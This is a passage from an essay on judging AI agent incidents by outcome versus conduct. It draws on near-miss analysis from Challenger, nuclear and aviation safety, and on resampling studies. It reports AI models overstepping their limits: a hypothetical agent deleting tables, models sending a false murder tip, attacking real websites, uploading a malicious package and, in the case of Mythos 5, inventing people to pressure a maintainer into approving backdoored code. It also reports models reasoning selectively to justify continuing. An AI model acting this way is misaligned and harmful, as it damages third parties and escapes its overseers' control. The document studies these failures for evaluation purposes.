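3. They investigated. Tests indicated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. They judged the erosion acceptable.
4. More flights came back with damaged rings. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found that gas had got past a first ring. Engineers and managers compared each new finding with damage they had already accepted, and the range of acceptable damage grew.
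5. The forecast for 28 January 1986 was far colder than for any earlier launch. The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the 1985 flight. NASA managers challenged them and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. They reviewed the evidence at each stage and had test results to support them, which makes the case more worrying than simple recklessness would be. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, and describes Challenger as a failure to bring together knowledge spread across many teams.

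The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he objected to the argument that NASA could safely accept a risk because it had flown with it before. He wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette gives a player little reason to feel comfortable about the second. By the formula for harmless trials, the 24 successful shuttle flights before the accident could only rule out a loss rate above about 12% per flight. Even that figure assumes that conditions stayed the same, and no earlier launch had been so cold.

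Feynman also thought that NASA had misread what the flights showed. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily. An engineer would say that the bridge had no safety factor because its design had failed. The erosion also varied from flight to flight and nobody understood why, so there was no reason to expect erosion on the next flight to stay within the range already seen.

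His objection applies equally to the shop. The instruction was to leave live data alone. Suppose the agent deletes a second unused table, then a third, and each time the developers decide that no action is needed. After a few months, the rule in practice is that the agent may delete live tables as long as nobody is using them. Nobody chose that rule, and the agent can't reliably follow it because it doesn't check which tables are in use.

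NASA made the same kind of mistake again with the shuttle Columbia, which was destroyed in 2003 after foam debris from the fuel tank struck it. BYU News notes that foam debris had also struck orbiters on at least seven earlier launches that came to no harm. Boeing relied on success in a different setting. Kroll and colleagues recount that it argued to regulators that a subsystem for the 737 MAX-8 needed no further evidence because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 system differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

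We should be careful about how much we infer from these cases, because we chose them knowing how they ended. Organizations also accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, but sociologists are less likely to write books about those. Knowing the ending also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated the probability that others without that knowledge would give it. We can learn from Challenger how a run of harmless flights can weaken a safety standard, but not how often accepting an anomaly leads to disaster.

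### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

People judging a decision are sometimes right to consider its outcome, and *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when. In their 1988 paper, the answer depends on *actor information*, meaning anything that only the decision-maker knew at the time. The outcome can be a clue to this information for people who lack it.

One of Baron and Hershey's examples comes from a study in which nurses read about a nurse who left a patient's bed rail down. In one version the patient fell out of bed, and in another nothing happened. The nurses judged her more harshly after the fall. This could be bias, but they might also have inferred from the fall that the patient was confused or restless and that she could see it. Baron and Hershey think someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by presuming that a bad result came from a bad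 decision. They also think outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew.

How much an evaluator knows about an AI agent's conduct depends on the log. A full log would show whether the agent checked the table first, so the harmless result adds little evidence. If the log records only that the agent tidied the database, the outcome deserves more weight, and the shop needs more detailed logs.

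Baron and Hershey also accept that when the frequency of an outcome is unknown, the results of many similar decisions are evidence of it, as with a run of harmless trials. Whether someone deserves more blame when the same act happens to cause harm is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as moral luck.

Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others which found that outcome bias shrank when people thought about the decision-maker's intentions before giving a rating. An easy precaution for the shop would be to give a reviewer the log up to the deletion, ask her how risky the command was, and only then tell her what the table contained.

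### Are harmless AI incidents overreported?

People can also overreact to a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% death rate to make the physician's decision difficult, and the students still rated him lower when his patient died. A shop that gets rid of a careful agent after one piece of bad luck makes the same mistake.

Some commentators think press coverage of the AI incidents of 2026 has made the public overreact. They say journalists cover these incidents like plane crashes, which make the news because they are rare and dramatic, while nobody reports the far more numerous times AI systems run without trouble. They also argue that many of the incidents look minor on closer inspection. In July, for example, an Anthropic model in automated testing sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website, whose spam filter caught it.

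The psychology behind this complaint is plausible. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews how the *availability heuristic*, the habit of relying on what comes easily to mind, could distort views of AI. Constant bad news could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and people may give too little weight to base rates even when they have them. The same habit can also make people complacent. If companies keep saying that their products are safe and well tested, people may believe it with or without good evidence. People may also underestimate the risk of disasters that have never happened, because they can't remember one. We therefore can't tell from this bias alone whether the public currently worries too much or too little.

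Davies and Roy-Stang mostly apply findings from other fields and suggest experiments to test them on AI. In the experiments on outcome bias and near misses described above, participants answered questions about physicians, gamblers, managers, pilots and storms. People probably make similar mistakes about AI agents, but we can't tell from those experiments how large the mistakes would be.

The commentators are right that nobody can work out how often AI systems misbehave by counting headlines. That also requires the number of runs, which companies should report when they disclose incidents. But the commentators' argument is a much weaker reason to play down a particular incident, because only runs in which the risky conduct could have occurred count as trials of it. In the shop example, with its invented figures, about 60 of 3,000 tasks would involve a look-alike table, so one unchecked deletion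 would mean a rate of one in 60 rather than one in 3,000.

The count of uneventful runs may also include near misses that nobody noticed. If nobody at the shop had read the log, the deletion of `orders_old_2` would have been counted as a routine job. Shuttle launches on which foam hit the orbiter would likewise count as uneventful if everyone came home.

The murder tip shows both sides of the dispute. Headlines about it may well have led readers to overestimate the danger, since the tip only reached a spam folder. But the model still invented evidence about a murder and sent it to a real website, and the spam filter didn't change how likely it is to do so again.

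## Why no harm followed: harmless act, safeguard or luck

An act may cause no harm because it could not have done damage, because a safeguard stopped it, or because circumstances happened to be favourable. If a system attempts something difficult, such as a break-in, it may also fail because it isn't good enough at it. The reason affects what we should expect next time. The Philadelphia murder tip ended up in spam, perhaps because a safeguard worked, but the police haven't explained why it went there.

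### Explaining the deleted table

The agent was lucky that deleting `orders_old_2` did no harm, unless it had checked that the table was unused. No program used that table, so deleting it could not have hurt anyone. But an agent that deletes whichever table looks like a test copy could delete one that a program needs.

When the log doesn't settle this, the developers can run the agent on a copy of the database in which a program does read `orders_old_2`. If the agent still deletes the table, its original decision didn't depend on the table being unused, and the lack of harm was luck.

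| Why no harm followed | What to expect on the next occasion | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The act could not have done damage | No harm, while the setting stays the same | The agent checked first, or could reach nothing of value |
| A safeguard stopped it | Harm whenever the safeguard fails | A record of the safeguard acting, and tests of how often it fails |
| Circumstances were favourable | Harm at the usual rate for such conduct | The agent acts the same way when the lucky fact changes |
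| The system lacked the skill | Harm more often once the system improves | Mistakes in the attempt, or a better model succeeding in a copy |

All four explanations concern the third factor in the expected-harm calculation, the chance of harm given the conduct. Even the most reassuring explanation depends on the setting. An agent that deletes tables in a throwaway database does no damage there, but it may behave the same way once someone connects it to live data. Something like this happened in the Anthropic security tests that led to break-ins at three outside organizations. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

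### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. (In a separate case, which Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) also covers, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.)

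The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. If the filter detected an automated submission, it worked as intended and would probably catch many similar ones. But UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, describes the item in the spam folder as the email generated when someone submits a tip. An ordinary mail filter could have rejected that email for its format or sender, regardless of the tip's content. In that case the good result was luck, and genuine tips may be going to spam too.

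The police could settle this by checking what happened to other tips that month. If genuine tips arrived and other automated ones didn't, the filter probably helped stop this one. The model left the name and contact fields blank, but that can't have been much of a warning sign, because PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) describes the site as a place for anonymous tips.

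Police staff were a second safeguard after the filter. They review every tip and look for corroboration before investigators follow it up, according to PhillyVoice. This tip never reached them. They might well have discarded it, because it was vague and gave no way to reach the supposed witness, but we don't know how often they recognise an invented witness. Anthropic's own monitoring took 72 days to find the tip, by TechRadar's count, so the company could not have warned the police in time if they had acted on it that summer.

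This tip was therefore unlikely to do serious harm even if the filter caught it by luck. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact", which seems a fair description of the outcomes. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the company also warned that the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful.

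### When the attempt fails for lack of skill

The second case comes from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that investigates the behaviour of AI agents. Its *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that had passed through a Portuguese web archive. On 28 May and 9 June, 899 of them went to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of these carried attack code. Cable and colleagues call the hacking attempts rudimentary and say they apparently failed. They don't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resemble activity they had attributed to OpenAI's agents. Global News' *An AI agent tried to hack Canadian government website, researchers say* reports that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no indication that anyone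 had compromised government systems.

The attempts may have failed because the site rejects input of this kind, in which case a designed safeguard worked as intended. The attack may also have been wrong for the software behind the site, so that it would have failed even against an unprotected version. Or there may have been nothing worth taking. The library's server logs would help to distinguish these explanations, because they may record whether the software detected and blocked the code or could not process it. TechRadar's article, by an executive at a security company, recommends relying on such logs because the receiving system, not the agent, writes them.

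The difference matters when a developer releases a better model. Suppose one model's crude attack works on one government site in 100, and a more capable successor's attack works on 20 in 100 (both figures are invented). If the two models attempt break-ins equally often and each success does the same damage, the expected harm rises twentyfold. Lack of skill is the least reassuring of the four explanations because developers are working hard to remove it.

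A failed break-in at one site is weak evidence that similar conduct will fail at the next. On 17 June, agents tried a simple attack on a US Department of Education site and failed. Cable and colleagues think that those agents were answering a test question about school counsellors and bullying, with no instruction to hack anything. The next day, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Australian Medicare statistics, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The portal held aggregate data, and the government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

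A successor might be better behaved as well as more skilled. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions than Mythos 5, the model involved in another of the year's incidents. But the PropensityBench evidence gives no reason to expect greater capability alone to improve behaviour, so the evaluator has to measure the new model's behaviour. Until she does, the old model's failed attempt is a reason to suspect that the new one may try too, but it is very little evidence of whether the new one would succeed.

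### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have long needed to score events in which nothing terrible happened. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which calculates how close an event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts start from a probabilistic model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. They then work through the event:

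1. They treat everything that failed in the event as certain to have failed.
2. They give everything that worked its ordinary chance of failing, as if they didn't know that it had worked.
3. They add up the probabilities of the combinations that would still have led to core damage.

The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given the event. When a fault goes undetected for months, the analysts instead calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage during that time. An event counts as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

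In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. In one spot, only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold back the coolant. The lining was there to resist corrosion and wasn't designed to take the pressure alone, but it held and nobody was hurt. Counting two other faults in the plant's emergency cooling equipment, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the plant's condition had added about six in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year.

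That is six times the threshold for a significant precursor, but the plant would still very probably have avoided core damage that year. A near miss can be among an industry's worst even when harm was unlikely, because severity and exposure matter too. If 100 plants had been in the same condition, with independent risks, the chance of at least one damaged core would have been about 45%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that many customers use.

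The second step in the method is the most useful for AI incidents because it stops an analyst from counting luck as a safeguard. At the shop, she would treat the unchecked deletion as certain and ignore that this particular table was unused. If half of the look-alike tables are in use and one in 20 attempts to restore a backup fails, the deletion had a 2.5% chance of causing a permanent loss. To do this properly, she needs a model of the whole system with defensible failure rates. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building such models, but a small shop is unlikely to have one.

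### Event Risk Classification in aviation

Airlines have a quicker method, which relies on judgement. A working group of airline safety specialists called ARMS published Event Risk Classification in 2010 to help airlines decide which of their many incident reports need attention first. The analyst asks two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? Barriers that had already failed don't count. The answers give a score:

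| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |

An event that could not have become an accident scores 1. The last column is for cases in which only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident.

For the shop, the most credible accident is the deletion of `orders_2` and the permanent loss of every open order. That could close a small business, so it belongs in the top row. The instruction to leave live data alone had already failed, and no permission limit or reviewer would have blocked the deletion. The fact that `orders_old_2` was unused isn't a barrier, because nobody arranged it to prevent damage. The only possible barrier left is the backups. If they are stored separately and the developers have practised restoring them,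 the barriers are limited and the event scores 102. If they are on the same volume as the data, as at PocketOS, it scores 2,500.

The harmless outcome does not belong in this calculation, but a fact that the developers can check in minutes changes the score by a factor of about 25. They should count the backups only once. The earlier sum counted them as reducing the severity of the harm, and an analyst who did so both here and in the second question would understate the risk.

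The Philadelphia tip would score much lower. Its most credible consequence is that detectives waste time on a false lead, and a person was still going to review the tip, so a score of 4 seems about right. Someone who thought the police might credibly arrest an innocent man could argue for 21. Either score would apply only to the event in that setting, so an evaluator would still need to find out what the same model does on a website where nobody reviews the forms.

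### What "it could easily have happened" means

Users of these methods must decide which alternatives to take seriously. The agent deleted one table and could have deleted the next. It could also have deleted the whole database, but most people would call that less credible. They may mean it was less likely or would have taken a bigger change from what happened. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters to risk.

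Duncan Pritchard's 2015 article *Risk* challenges the standard view that risk depends on probability. It compares two imagined bombs. The first goes off only if a particular set of numbers comes up in a lottery, at odds of about 14 million to one. The second goes off only if three absurd things all happen: the weakest horse wins the Grand National by an enormous distance, a minor football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen decides to say a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that the two bombs are equally likely to go off. He still thinks the first is riskier, because it would go off if a few lottery balls fell slightly differently, whereas the second would go off only if the world changed a great deal.

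Pritchard's *modal account* of risk uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have gone. A world is close to ours if it differs only slightly. The risk of an outcome depends on the closeness of the nearest world in which it happens. The definition of a near miss also relies on closeness, so calling something a near miss doesn't tell us how probable the harm was.

Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach reply in *Varieties of Risk* (2020) that closeness is badly suited to what people need a concept of risk for. They want to keep the probabilistic account but pair it with a different one, often called the *normic account*. On this view, an outcome is risky to the extent that it would be normal, meaning that it would need little special explanation. This supports Pritchard's conclusion about the bombs, because the Queen starting to speak Polish would need a special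 explanation, while one set of lottery numbers coming up instead of another would not.

The two newer accounts, modal and normic, can differ on how much risk there was when a safeguard worked. Suppose a careful reviewer at the shop is about to approve the deletion of `orders_2` by mistake, but a colleague asks her a question, and she looks again and refuses. Very little would have had to change for the colleague not to ask, so on the modal account the risk was high. On the normic account it was lower, because a careful reviewer's mistake would need an explanation. An evaluator who goes by probability would ask how often she approves deletions that she should refuse.

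The choice can also change which of two systems looks worse. Suppose one company's agent picks a table to delete at random from 1,000 similar ones, one of which is in use. Another company's agent can destroy live data only if three separate checks all fail, and the developers multiplied the failure rates to get one in 1,000. The probabilities are equal, but the first agent looks riskier on both the modal and the normic account. I would worry more about the second, because its figure depends on the checks failing independently, and one wrong setting could disable all three. The first agent's figure comes from counting tables.

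Closeness is also a poor guide when many customers use the same model. The probability that at least one shop loses its orders is much higher with 1,000 shops than with one, but the nearest world in which that happens may be no closer, and the loss may be no more normal. An evaluator deciding whether to keep a model in service therefore needs probabilities, even rough ones. Closeness and normality are more useful for choosing which incidents to investigate when nobody has estimated the probabilities, and a surprising failure can point to a fault that the estimates didn't account for.

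### When to credit a safeguard

*Inherent risk* is the risk without safeguards, and *residual risk* is what remains given how well the safeguards actually work. In the earlier figures, the expected harm from the shop's agent was $24,000 a month when nobody reviewed its deletions. A reviewer who stopped nine in ten bad deletions would reduce that to $2,400, and one who stopped half would reduce it to $12,000. Each deletion the reviewer stops is evidence that the agent is prone to delete, which raises the estimate of inherent risk. It is also slight evidence that the reviewer is effective.

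In Srivastava's method, an evaluator classifies the possible consequences by their inherent severity and doesn't lower the class just because a safeguard exists. That seems right, because the class determines how strict the rules of evidence are. If having a reviewer were enough to lower the class, the shop would need less evidence that the reviewer works. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failures. Nobody has yet validated his proposed method, but this requirement is hard to object to.

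An incident is a realistic test of the safeguard, but only one test. By the formula for runs of harmless trials, one successful block supports 95% confidence only that the safeguard works more than 5% of the time. To claim a success rate above 95% with the same confidence, the shop would need 59 independent attempts, all blocked. It would also have to count any attempts that got past the safeguard unnoticed.

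Why the safeguard worked also matters. An opinion piece on the public-service site Apolitical separates errors caught by a designed control from those that somebody happened to notice. In its example, an extradition case, England's Crown Prosecution Service cited two legal authorities that don't exist, perhaps because of generative AI. The citations were carried from one document to another and went unnoticed through the stage at which a court gives permission to proceed, but were discovered before the main hearing. The prosecutors then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. The writer accepts that this was proportionate, but adds that it can't show whether other lawyers use the same workflow, or whether anything except an alert reader would catch the next false citation. Alert readers do protect the court, but nobody can say how often one will be present.

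A safeguard may also fail together with whatever it protects, as the backups at PocketOS did. And an agent that meets resistance may look for a way round it, which most mechanical faults don't do. In a British test that summer, after a human maintainer refused malicious code, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press for the code's approval. The reviewer at the shop may be reliable against an agent that deletes tables by mistake but much less reliable against one that argues with her.

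Sometimes the safeguard is missing. Anthropic believes the break-ins during its security tests would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. UA.News reports that, in separate tests with web forms, the company said its model had submitted some forms by mistake because it expected another page asking for confirmation.

UA.News also reports that Anthropic has built new tools that blocked all of the unwanted actions when it reran them. This is much better evidence than a single lucky block, because Anthropic deliberately tested the tools and could see whether they worked. But Anthropic already knew of those actions when it built the tools, so the tools may do worse on new ones.

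Developers can get credit for good safeguards under these standards without waiting for something to go wrong dozens of times. The shop's developers could add 59 bad deletions to the reviewer's queue, using a copy of the database, and count how many she approves. The Philadelphia police could do the same with invented tips.

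## Rerunning the same situation to estimate how often a model would do it again

The shop learns how often a bad deletion gets past the reviewer by testing her, but it still doesn't know how often the agent would attempt one. The developers have seen only one unchecked deletion, which could have come from an agent that deletes the table nearly every time or from one that does so one time in fifteen.

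*Resampling* means rerunning a model many times from a saved point in a recorded session to see how often it acts the same way. The same starting text can lead to different actions because, at each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

### Resampling the deletion

The shop's developers would go about it like this:

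1. They save the session, including the agent's instructions and everything it had read, written and done.
2. They choose a decision point. Here they cut the record just before the command that deleted `orders_old_2`.
3. They run the model from that point many times, say 100, on a copy of the database.
4. They classify each continuation by what the agent does. Suppose it deletes the table unchecked in 60 runs, first checks whether any program uses it in 30, and asks a developer in 10.
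5. They give the rate with its interval. For 60 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.
6. They edit the record and repeat the exercise. For example, they might add a line showing that a program read the table that morning.

If the agent still deletes the table in about 60 runs after the edit, it ignores evidence that the table is in use. If it deletes the table in only five, it uses such evidence when shown it but doesn't look for it. In that case, the shop could prevent many bad deletions by showing the time of last use beside each table's name.

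The reruns also let the developers compare the 60 deletions with the 40 runs in which the agent held back, a count missing from the log.

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine security test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations.

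In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unconnected to the test. When the project's maintainer refused, the model invented people to press for approval. The maintainer refused again and the session ran out of time, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). AISI found no real-world harm, but said it had been narrowly avoided in several cases, by human vigilance rather than by a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

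AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These totals are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that these are counts, not rates, and that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

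Runs are a better unit to count than actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs (3%). The exact 95% intervals, 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, overlap slightly.

The interval for Mythos 5 assumes that every run had the same chance of an unsanctioned action and that no run affected another. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the most extreme case, eight of the nine runs that went wrong did so only because of what the first had left behind. Without those eight, Mythos 5 would have one spontaneous case in 35 runs, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

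Conditions also varied between runs, because an error in some of the task prompts led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though it also saw this conduct in runs with correct instructions. The 21% is therefore an average over a particular mix of runs with faulty and correct prompts. It may also be too low, because AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and some of the 34 clean runs may have ended before the agent tried anything.

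### The October follow-ups

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. AISI (2026) repeated that the incident had caused no real-world harm, but said it was still serious enough to need a thorough response. In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran the model in it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

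When Anthropic reran the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. If Anthropic ran each model 100 times, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 74% to 90% for Mythos 5 and 7% to 21% for the model at 13%, so chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

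The 83% attack rate shows that a model that had reached that point in the session would usually attack, so the original attack was not a fluke from there. Infobae reports that once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. An evaluator should therefore credit the maintainer for the harmless result, and the model hardly at all.

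One of Anthropic's edits had a much larger effect. When the researchers wrote into the model's own notes, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people, the share of reruns in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. But when AISI's researchers tried something that sounds similar, making it clear that the target was a real person outside the test, the model attacked as often as before, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

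The two results may be compatible. AISI gave the model a fact, whereas Anthropic rewrote the notes so that the model appeared to have already drawn the conclusion. Punto Informatico reports that during an attack, Mythos 5 almost never considered whether its actions might be harmful. So the model may act on a concern about harm that is already in its reasoning but seldom form one from the evidence. The two teams also used different simulations and may have started from different points, which could explain some of the gap. Either way, 13% is the wrong figure for predicting what the model will do in use, because nobody will write the concern into its notes.

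### A break-in that the model stopped

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, had already applied resampling to the company's own incidents, in which a wrong setting connected supposedly offline security tests to the internet. In one test, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target because the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the real internet. After many checks, it concluded that this was a sealed replica, and it broke into neighbouring systems that it took for other competitors' targets. More than 450 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

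Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, letting it take up to ten further actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. The original halt is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it appears.

Anthropic is unsure what this implies for a longer session. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if the same misreading of the situation carries over from one stretch to the next, the model might stop early in one case out of 18 and never stop in the others. Even the more favourable assumption is not very reassuring, because an intruder can do a great deal of damage in 120 actions.

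Anthropic chose to rerun the model from this point because the model had stopped there. A model with a small chance of stopping at each of many points will probably stop somewhere, but few reruns from that point will stop there again. So the 5.5% shows that the model was unlikely to stop at this point, but not that it would probably never have stopped.

Anthropic then edited the record. With a fictitious company name in place of the real one, the model never stopped. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped in 100% of reruns. When they began it with a neutral opening instead, it stopped in 14%. This suggests that merely inserting text into the model's reasoning can change the rate, so the 100% should be compared with 14% rather than 5.5%.

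Another edit to the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. When rerun from the point where it lost its target, the model gave up within four turns every time. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns. In a separate incident in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, couldn't because of an error in Anthropic's software, and broke into outside systems. A propensity measured in tests that don't let the model quit may therefore be too high for settings that do.

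### Attacks that reached real systems

In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages in isolation, but one of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

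This conduct closely resembles what Mythos 5 did in the UK test. Both times it tried to spread malicious code through a public channel to reach a simulated target. The code in the UK test needed a maintainer's approval, while other machines could install the PyPI package before anyone had approved it. An evaluator who judged by outcomes would treat the upload as a serious breach and the UK case as a failed attempt, although the model's propensity may have been the same in both.

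Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Unlike Mythos 5, it wrote openly that the company was real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran all three models with edited records:

| Model and decision point | What Anthropic changed | What the model did in reruns |
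|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Nothing | Carried on in about 45% |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | Carried on in about 45% |
| | Added a line stating outright that the host was real | Never uploaded the package by that route |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% |
| | Made the company fictitious | Never stopped |
| | Began its reasoning with "this is real" | Always stopped |
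| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | Acted against the company in 69% |
| | Added a record of a long-established business | Acted in 67% |
| | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted in 23%, nearly always by reading only |
| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Never acted |

The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If so, the interval is about 54% to 81% for the unedited record and about 12% to 37% with the notice, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The zero in the last row is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

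The edits suggest that the two models need different remedies for similar-looking conduct. Opus 4.7 mostly respected a clear statement that it lacked permission, so a developer could reduce this risk considerably by listing the permitted targets. None of the four prompts did this. Mythos 5 needed something closer to proof that its target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

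Reminders had less effect on Mythos 5 the longer it kept working after reading them. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when it read this message immediately before acting, but in only 55% after one further turn of its own work and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a *momentum effect* and saw the same pattern in the other two models. If the shop's agent behaves similarly, an instruction at the start of a long session to leave live data alone may have much less effect by the time the agent reaches the look-alike table.

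### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributes the conduct to *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

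An innocent explanation should be ruled out first. The prompts said the models had no internet access, so a model that relied on its prompt might reasonably have treated a lifelike website as a good imitation. In that case, the people who connected the test to the internet deserve most of the blame.

Anthropic showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions during the incident. However, the copies had not read that there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to think she is in a simulation should discount realistic details, so some of this gap may be due to sensible reasoning.

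The reruns are harder to explain as an honest mistake. If Mythos 5 had uploaded the package only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often. When the reruns included signs that the environment was real, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload just as often. Writing that a target might be real isn't quite the same as expecting it to be, and the model did hold back when told outright that the target was real. But a careful agent would avoid publishing malicious code even if it only suspected that the target was real.

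Anthropic also paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it decided on the upload, but did so less often as the session went on. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. It admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of answers against 13%).

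The research model shows why asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for rerunning it. In 225 of 300 answers, it wrote that it would not proceed if it were certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued its task anyway, usually after either arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

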